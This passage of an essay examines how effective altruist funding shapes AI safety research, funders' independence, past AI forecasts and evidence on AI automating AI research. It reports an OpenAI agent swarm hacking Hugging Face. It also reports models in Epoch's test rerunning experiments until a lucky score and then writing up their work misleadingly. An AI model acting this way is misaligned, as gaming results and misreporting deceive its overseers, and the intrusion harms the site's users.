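A cut that was minor for Good Ventures could therefore remove most of a grantee's income. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), apologised to the groups for the surprise and called relying so heavily on one funder a structural risk.

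Moskovitz generally thought the work valuable in expectation, but he said that defending it took time and energy, and that some of it damaged the reputation of the wider movement. Research on whether digital minds can suffer, for example, might make people think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios". His concern about appearances affected which questions researchers could get funding to study, even when he thought the questions worth asking. This is stronger evidence of a funder's influence than Cremer and Kemp's account, because the funder himself explained the decision.

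According to a comment on *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, the Navigation Fund had not listed the charities it rescued because at least one of them thought being named would be bad publicity.

Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund anything "right-coded" in American politics. A commenter replied, "This is false," without giving details. Others pointed to its three grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union's criminal justice centre. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had funded people on the right, but not what it was willing to do after June 2024. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, and also a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. Habryka probably exaggerated a real restriction.

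Donors are entitled to choose their causes. Most of the animal groups found other support, but digital minds research did worse because fewer donors were interested in it. The damage from losing a funder therefore depends heavily on whether another will support the work.

### From volunteers to professionals

Most early singularitarians had nothing to lose by criticizing AI companies, but that is less true of their successors. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* says that starting pay for technical safety researchers is around $1 million a year, including shares, at some employers. Researchers who campaigned to shut the industry down would risk that income and their access to the models they study. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, because companies keep those models closed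 and universities can't afford to train their own.

Campos and Schiff think AI safety could learn from Henry Spira, an American animal rights campaigner. Spira won concessions from companies such as Revlon by threatening them with bad publicity while talking regularly to their employees. People in AI safety have plenty of friends inside AI companies but can apply far less public pressure. Campos and Schiff trace this partly to the movement's tendency to treat AI risk as a technical problem, which gives ordinary people little to do.

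Grants probably reinforced that habit but didn't create it, since Yudkowsky was treating the danger as an engineering problem years before any large foundation took an interest. As in the civil rights case, the money came later and mostly strengthened a professional wing, though AI safety hardly had a mass movement for it to weaken.

### Warnings that helped to build AI

Some singularitarian money and attention went to the companies that singularitarians came to fear. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, to Peter Thiel, then the Singularity Institute's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Yudkowsky had told people for years that superhuman AI was possible and enormously important. An investor who believed him could fund safety research or back the people most likely to build superhuman AI,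 and Thiel did both.

People still argue about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Critics say that it sped up dangerous research. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly later, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over safety. No one can know what would have happened without it. The grant was nearly a quarter of all the donations OpenAI said it had received, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so a lack of donations would probably not have held OpenAI back for long.

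### Gleiberman's "Trojan horse"

Mollie Gleiberman makes a much stronger accusation in *Effective Altruism* (2023), a working paper she wrote as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. She calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its public focus on bed nets and careful charity evaluation hid a plan to steer research and policy on AI and biotechnology. In her account, this plan suited both the movement's transhumanist founders and donors who had invested in those technologies.

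She writes that by the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarian politics had come to embarrass transhumanists who wanted to be taken seriously. In a 2002 strategy document, James Hughes advised transhumanists to emphasise safety, fairness and government action. Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute was telling donors that no other small gift would do as much good, and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing, argued that curing it would save more lives than feeding the hungry.

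Nick Bostrom then connected this optimism with fear. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he estimated that colonising our local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He concluded that a utilitarian should still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because a catastrophe that prevented colonisation altogether would lose far more lives than any delay. Gleiberman thinks this allowed transhumanists to talk about caution while keeping their original goal. She compares it to inoculation, in which people admit a few faults in their project early to protect it from worse attacks.

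Gleiberman shows convincingly that longtermists inherited ideas from transhumanists, and that the same people made many of the same arguments in 2002 and 2022. Her evidence of concealment is much weaker, since Hughes, Bostrom and the Singularity Institute all wrote in public. Holden Karnofsky's career is also hard to reconcile with concealment. He co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find good charities, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012, and only later became one of the most important funders of AI safety. He seems to have changed his mind, which is a simpler explanation than a long-concealed plan.

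Someone who joined to fight malaria and then found that most of the talk was about AI could still reasonably feel misled. But their complaint would be about how the movement recruits, and it would be just as fair if no donor had ever owned shares in an AI company.

### Why money can't explain everything

Gleiberman's own history shows that the ideas came before the large donors. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about superhuman AI when the movement had very little money, so money cannot be why they first believed in it. Selection by funders may still explain why their ideas spread further than others, and why someone who joined in 2024 would meet so many people who shared those ideas.

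Funders have also paid people to disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave one of its top prizes, worth $50,000, to economists who argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect AI to transform or destroy the world soon. A year earlier, effective altruists had held a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. A writer using the pseudonym Sven Rone entered an essay about the movement's dependence on very rich donors. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael 2023) quotes Rone's warning that attacks on Bankman-Fried's image could damage the movement's reputation too. Rone did not win a prize, and Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed about two months later. The contest shows that effective altruists were willing to hear criticism, though the judges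 missed what turned out to be the most important entry. Few people can make a career of winning prizes, so they are also a poor substitute for salaries.

Some grantees criticize their funders openly. Habryka has said that Open Philanthropy may have done more harm than good, even though it supported Lightcone for years. He also described how nervous people had become about what Moskovitz would tolerate. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect, said he had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it. Few donors would discuss this in public with someone they had stopped funding. Still, a cautious grantee could conclude from Habryka's case that it was safer to say nothing, even if his criticism had no part in the decision to stop funding him.

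### Does the movement fund itself?

Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that effective altruism has become "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. He says money for AI safety mostly supports a self-selecting community with its own conferences, think tanks and fellowships. He also thinks the spending does not meet the movement's own standards, because nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI safe and much safety research has made AI more capable.

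Davis's figures don't establish that the movement *mostly* funds itself, because he counts grants by cause rather than by whether the recipients are members. A grant for AI safety can go to a university laboratory where nobody is an effective altruist. Long-term risks received about 58% of the Coefficient grants he counted. If members received none of the other grants, they would have to receive about 86% of the grants for long-term risks to reach half of the total. That share would be lower if members also received some of the other grants, as they may have.

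Berger concedes part of the point in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview for the news site Semafor. He says that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside effective altruism, but also that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure". A good test would be to take a random sample of grants and count how many recipients already had friends, former colleagues or housemates among the people who approved them.

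Other money clearly benefits those outside the movement. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, a forum post about the July 2026 gift, drew a complaint that global health funders should support a wider range of charity evaluators. That is a reasonable worry about who makes the decisions, but most of the money ends up with poor families who have never heard of effective altruism. Fore (2026), in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, reports that a popular technology podcast prompted a wave of gifts for farmed animals such as chickens and pigs.

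Davis's argument is stronger if he is describing only AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues had already found that building a community and producing knowledge were part of the same process in that field, and grants help connect the two.

### AI wealth and the companies that produce it

The movement's funding may soon circulate through AI companies as well. Effective altruists encouraged people to work on AI safety inside these companies. Many employees have become rich from their company shares, and some donate to organisations that study or inspect the same companies.

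Berger thinks AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure depends on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion. Spending 5%, the minimum that American law generally requires of private foundations, would come to $18.5 billion, or about $9 billion if the shares also lost half their value. Anthropic's listing has since made part of the estimate more certain, but not all of its employees have decided what to do with their money.

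A small share of the $37 billion would change AI safety completely. Five per cent of it is about as much as all charitable funders together expect to spend on the field in 2026. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a debate on philanthropy and democracy with the worry that the money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it.

More donors should make grantees freer, but only if they decide separately. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. That was roughly a fifth of the total reported for that year in Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new wealth. If a hundred new donors all follow Coefficient's advice, an applicant it rejects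 will be no better off.

Anthropic is at the centre of the dispute about independence. It has promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake that AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) values at about $70 billion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that charities are already preparing to expand. AFP notes that many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization".

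Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. More independent funding wouldn't answer the second complaint, which is about values, because someone who owns no shares in AI companies might still think that AIs should inherit the world.

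Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Campos and Schiff warn that such ties may discourage the movement's main organisations from funding work that looks too hostile to the AI industry. Open Philanthropy made the last of its four large grants to MIRI in 2020, before MIRI began campaigning to stop AI development. This is consistent with the warning, but also with Open Philanthropy's earlier doubts about MIRI's technical work.

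However, Williams's title is an overstatement. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, although a ban could have cost him a fortune. MIRI wants the whole industry to stop. People with ties to AI companies can evidently oppose them, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do so as often or as early as people without such ties.

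Alice Crary, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, warns in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026) that philanthropy can be "mere reputation laundering", as when gas companies advertise their work with conservationists. An AI company's gifts could do a lot of good and still make people reluctant to criticise it. Charities that depend on such gifts, or hope to receive them, have an obvious reason to be tactful.

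### What would make scrutiny independent

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two main outside organisations to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient had helped start and had given $36 million the previous November. Berger said organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He also doubted that companies should regulate themselves, and said government institutes had struggled to keep their staff.

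Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That may become true, but it fits the Redwood grant less well. Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had gone public when Redwood received its $36 million. Redwood was also less dependent on the company it examined than an ordinary auditor is. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for advising it, and Enron collapsed the next year in an enormous fraud.

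Scrutiny paid for with AI shares would be more exposed to the funder's financial interests. If the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund keeps its whole $70 billion stake, an investigation that lowers Anthropic's share price by 1% will cost the fund $700 million, or about 19 times the Redwood grant. The fund's managers might accept that loss, but nobody should have to rely on their generosity. The bias could also make scrutiny of other companies harsher, since donors with a fortune in Anthropic shares might welcome criticism of OpenAI.

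Several changes would help, and each deals with a different weakness:

- Donors could sell their AI shares before funding scrutiny, so that a damaging report would not make them poorer.
- Funders could give investigators an endowment, or a grant lasting many years that they can't withdraw after an unwelcome report.
- A public body could choose the investigator, because an organisation that hopes for another invitation from OpenAI has a reason to go easy on it.
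- Contracts could guarantee the right to publish, with redactions only for security or privacy and an outside judge to settle disputes.
- Investigators could agree not to work for the companies they examine for a year or two afterwards, as some government officials already do.

A tax on AI companies could pay for all this and let public institutes offer better salaries. But governments have their own interests, and an administration that fears a stock market fall may not welcome bad news about the country's largest companies. It would be safer to have at least two investigators with different funders look at every serious incident. Readers could then compare the reports and have some chance of noticing if a funder had influenced one of them.

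## Whether the forecasts and the research have earned trust

The movement's broadest forecast, that AI would become extremely capable, has held up well. Its early predictions of when this would happen were badly wrong, and outside reviewers had a low opinion of most of its early research. Bad conduct by members would not make their claims about AI false.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for building a self-improving AI that would surpass people, and thought 2005 would be better. He called the target a deadline rather than the most likely date, because he wanted AI to arrive before destructive nanotechnology. He wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on delaying until 2020.

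In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, collected several of Yudkowsky's forecasts. Around 1999 Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest. Soon afterwards the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute never built such an AI, and the nanotechnology he feared still doesn't exist. Yudkowsky has since disowned much of what he wrote then, so these misses count for less against his present views. But they show that an intelligent person who had thought hard about the subject could be confidently wrong by decades.

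The *Plan* did better on some details. Yudkowsky called source code the natural domain of AI and expected programming tools to be its first big business, which is close to what happened. He also hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the movement's money, and they did. But he was wrong about how people would build AI. He wrote that it would take a tremendous amount of brilliant, original programming, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. Today's models come mostly from fairly simple training methods and enormous amounts of data and computing power. This error matters for safety because a plan for controlling a mind that programmers design by hand may not work on one they train.

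### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* listed predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded the 2009 predictions himself, judging 115 of the 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a hit rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong organised an outside check of the predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers through LessWrong to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated only about 42% as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with new volunteers for the 2019 predictions, they rated more than half as outright false.

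Much of the gap comes from how generously a judge reads each prediction. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition was on sale by then, but most people still typed. A judge who asks whether the technology existed will rate the prediction higher than one who asks whether most people used it.

Neither hit rate is much evidence about the singularity. Anyone can get a high score by making easy predictions, and a simple count gives a forecast about keyboards the same weight as one about human-level AI. Kurzweil's most important prediction, that AI will match people by 2029, is not due for another three years and sounds much less eccentric than it did in 1999.

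### Forecasts since 2024

Most recent forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he isn't a neutral judge, but most of the questions he chose have public answers.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
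| FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
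| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an important open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. He had considered himself bullish, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

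Few of these forecasters are singularitarians. The closest comparison is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's group that described a rapid takeoff to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later revised this to about 75%. At those speeds, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. They were grading their own work, and different ways of averaging gave results from 58% to 84%. Todd's range is 70–90%. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

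People who took a singularity seriously predicted this period better than most people who didn't. That is evidence in their favour, but it covers less than two years and mostly one trend. Someone who always expects fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast, and the same habit led Yudkowsky to expect superhuman AI around 2010.

### Whether AI has begun to improve itself

Good's intelligence explosion requires that AI can do AI research and that each improvement makes the next one easier. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a hard test of the first requirement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better training method. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from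 its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Both models also reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then wrote up their work misleadingly. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did not fully solve the task either. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating its own development, but that recent models did much better than models from a year earlier would have. The test covers a single discovery, so a different one might have given a different result.

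AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do it alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

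If the doubling is real, AI must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods must contribute three units to raise the total from two to four. Researchers also need computers to run experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so finding methods three times as fast with the same computers takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

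Cotra estimates that the necessary boost was four to nine times when the acceleration began and is perhaps ten times now, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. Cotra works at METR, though not on this study, and used to work at Open Philanthropy, so she belongs to the network whose forecasts are in question.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One measured doubling cannot establish that the speed-up will keep growing, as an explosion requires. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. According to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published that November, progress could slow down as well as speed up, and people still set research priorities and judge which results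 to pursue. The futurist Ramez Naam had made a sceptic's case in September, before METR's study appeared, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026).

Better evidence may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful in AI research are also becoming harder to measure. AI is clearly helping people build better AI, but nobody has yet shown that this will lead to Good's intelligence explosion.

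### What no forecast has tested

The claim that superintelligence would be catastrophic or wonderful remains untested, because nobody has built one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review is useful evidence about those models, but it doesn't show how a much more capable one would behave.

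A good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't help much in predicting how a superintelligence would behave either. Forecasters can learn from hundreds of past test scores, but there has never been a superintelligence. Someone who correctly predicted a score of 94% on a mathematics test has shown that they understand a trend, not that they can tell what a mind far cleverer than ours would do.

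### What GiveWell made of the Singularity Institute

Some of the institute's most careful critics thought its subject was important. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

Readers then argued about tiny probabilities. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund, thought a lifetime of good donations might reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average, even without counting future generations. Karnofsky replied that he would happily pay to avert a one-in-a-billion disaster if he trusted the number, but he said he had no basis for putting the institute's chance of success above any particular figure.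 He also complained that the arguments he heard for such charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the charity or its plans.

Two years later he set out his case at length. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections to its ideas:

- Even an AI that experts had carefully proved "Friendly" would probably be disastrous. He put the chance above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
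- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve goals. He expected it to be a tool, like Google Maps, which works out the best route and leaves the driver to decide.
- The institute's scenario depended on many uncertain steps. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

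Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation, which he said had few impressive endorsements, published little research and set itself no demanding tests. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to back this up. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't prove that the writer can play. The 2009 theft had cost the institute about 22% of that year's budget, and he considered it a major failure of hiring or financial controls. He still praised the staff's sincere wish to help the world, and thought the institute's new leaders were an improvement.

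### The institute's reply

The institute responded unusually well for a charity to Karnofsky's advice against donating to it. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, saw a draft of the critique and generally agreed, saying that each complaint was either correct or one that the institute had never answered in clear writing. The institute had recently published a strategic plan and begun issuing monthly updates, and within a year it had handed over its rationality training and its conferences to others. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky was still asking who did what. The staff described technical workshops, and Yudkowsky wanted to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as fast as he could, perhaps starting on Facebook.

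Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools. He argued that while a driver can check a route on a map, nobody could check a superintelligence's plan for curing cancer or running an economy. He added that a machine that chose which plans to display would also have to predict how people would react to them, so it could be dangerous without acting for itself.

Later developments have counted against parts of both positions. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool because nearly all existing software worked that way, but companies now sell AI agents and use them in their own research. He had considered that people might build agents in a race for power, but thought that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's theory anyway. The institute's plan to write down a Friendly set of goals has had little to do with how companies make models behave. Companies train models on examples and feedback,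 then test them and try again, which is closer to the trial and error that Karnofsky wanted.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky by then worked, reviewed the research more formally. It asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to read a selection of MIRI's papers and judge their quality and likely value for safety. The advisers compared all the work they reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other work the funder might support, but MIRI strongly disagreed.

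The reviewers could have been wrong, since they mostly came from mainstream machine learning and MIRI was studying abstract questions about idealised reasoners that few other people worked on. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly in recognition of its work drawing attention to the problem. It made a much larger grant in 2017, after a leading machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's new work on "logical induction", a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. That work was a real success, though funders were relying heavily on one reviewer's opinion.

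Karnofsky's later support for the field was only a partial reversal. In 2012 he had called the reduction of existential risk a promising cause, but had objected that a group isn't worth funding just because it is the only one working on a problem. In 2016, after he had talked to more machine-learning researchers and AI had improved quickly, he wrote that he had changed his mind about how important the danger was. He also said he worried less about a lack of short-term feedback, which had been one of his main complaints about the institute.

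Both of Karnofsky's changes of mind seem reasonable, but he had close personal ties to people in the field. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for the disclosure, but he still had a conflict of interest.

### Peer review and isolation

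Critics have faulted MIRI for publishing much of its early work itself, without peer review. That criticism is much weaker now that many AI safety papers pass review at leading conferences. But reviewers seldom repeat a paper's experiments.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine openly discussed their limitations. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. A new paper also can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. The results suggest that independent checking is uncommon in alignment research. They are weaker evidence that it is rarer there than elsewhere, because Navaie did not code ordinary machine-learning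 papers for comparison.

Safety researchers also work mostly with one another. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1% of links between co-authors were within one field. More than 85% of the connections between the two fields came from 5% of the papers, so the fields would become more separate if a few people stopped working across them.

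About 68% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics specialists, compared with about 74% for safety researchers. Any two specialisms would probably show some separation, and Roytburg and Miller did not compare these two with other pairs, such as computer vision and language processing. When they sorted papers by keywords, they found that 51% of the people with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so researchers' interests overlap more than their collaborations do.

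People who study how AI already affects job applicants or prisoners know a lot about how systems fail in use. Safety researchers who never work with them may repeat old mistakes, but this isolation doesn't make the safety researchers' conclusions false.

### Scandals

*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) argues that the public needs to understand the people who warn about AI before it can judge their warnings. This is fair when a warning depends on trust in the speaker. The best-known scandals are relevant to different kinds of trust, but none is evidence about what AI will do.

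Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX is the most serious evidence about how effective altruists judged people. Leading members had praised him and taken his money. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned some of them about his conduct years earlier, though not about the later theft from customers. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. Professional investors missed it too, and Sequoia lost more than $200 million. Effective altruists, whose movement teaches careful reasoning, therefore judged him about as poorly as ordinary financiers did.

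In 1996, aged 23, Nick Bostrom sent the Extropian mailing list an email that contained a racial slur and said that black people were less intelligent than white people. He published it himself in January 2023, after hearing that someone else was about to, and apologised. Critics thought the apology inadequate because he did not plainly reject the idea of genetic differences between races. Oxford investigated and concluded that he did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. The email is evidence about his own attitudes, so people can reasonably trust him less on who should shape humanity's future, where his values matter, but it has no bearing on whether his arguments about controlling a superintelligence are sound.

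The Zizians, a small group on the edge of the rationalist scene, raise concerns about violence and oversight. Duncan says that people have linked its members to six deaths, and prosecutors have charged several of them. At least two of the dead belonged to the group's own circle. Its leader had attended rationalist training, but by 2019 the group had turned against the organisations that ran it. Other rationalists later published warnings about the group, but the community had no good way to protect the isolated young people who were drawn in. The group has perhaps a dozen core members, so it is weak evidence about the thousands of people who read LessWrong.
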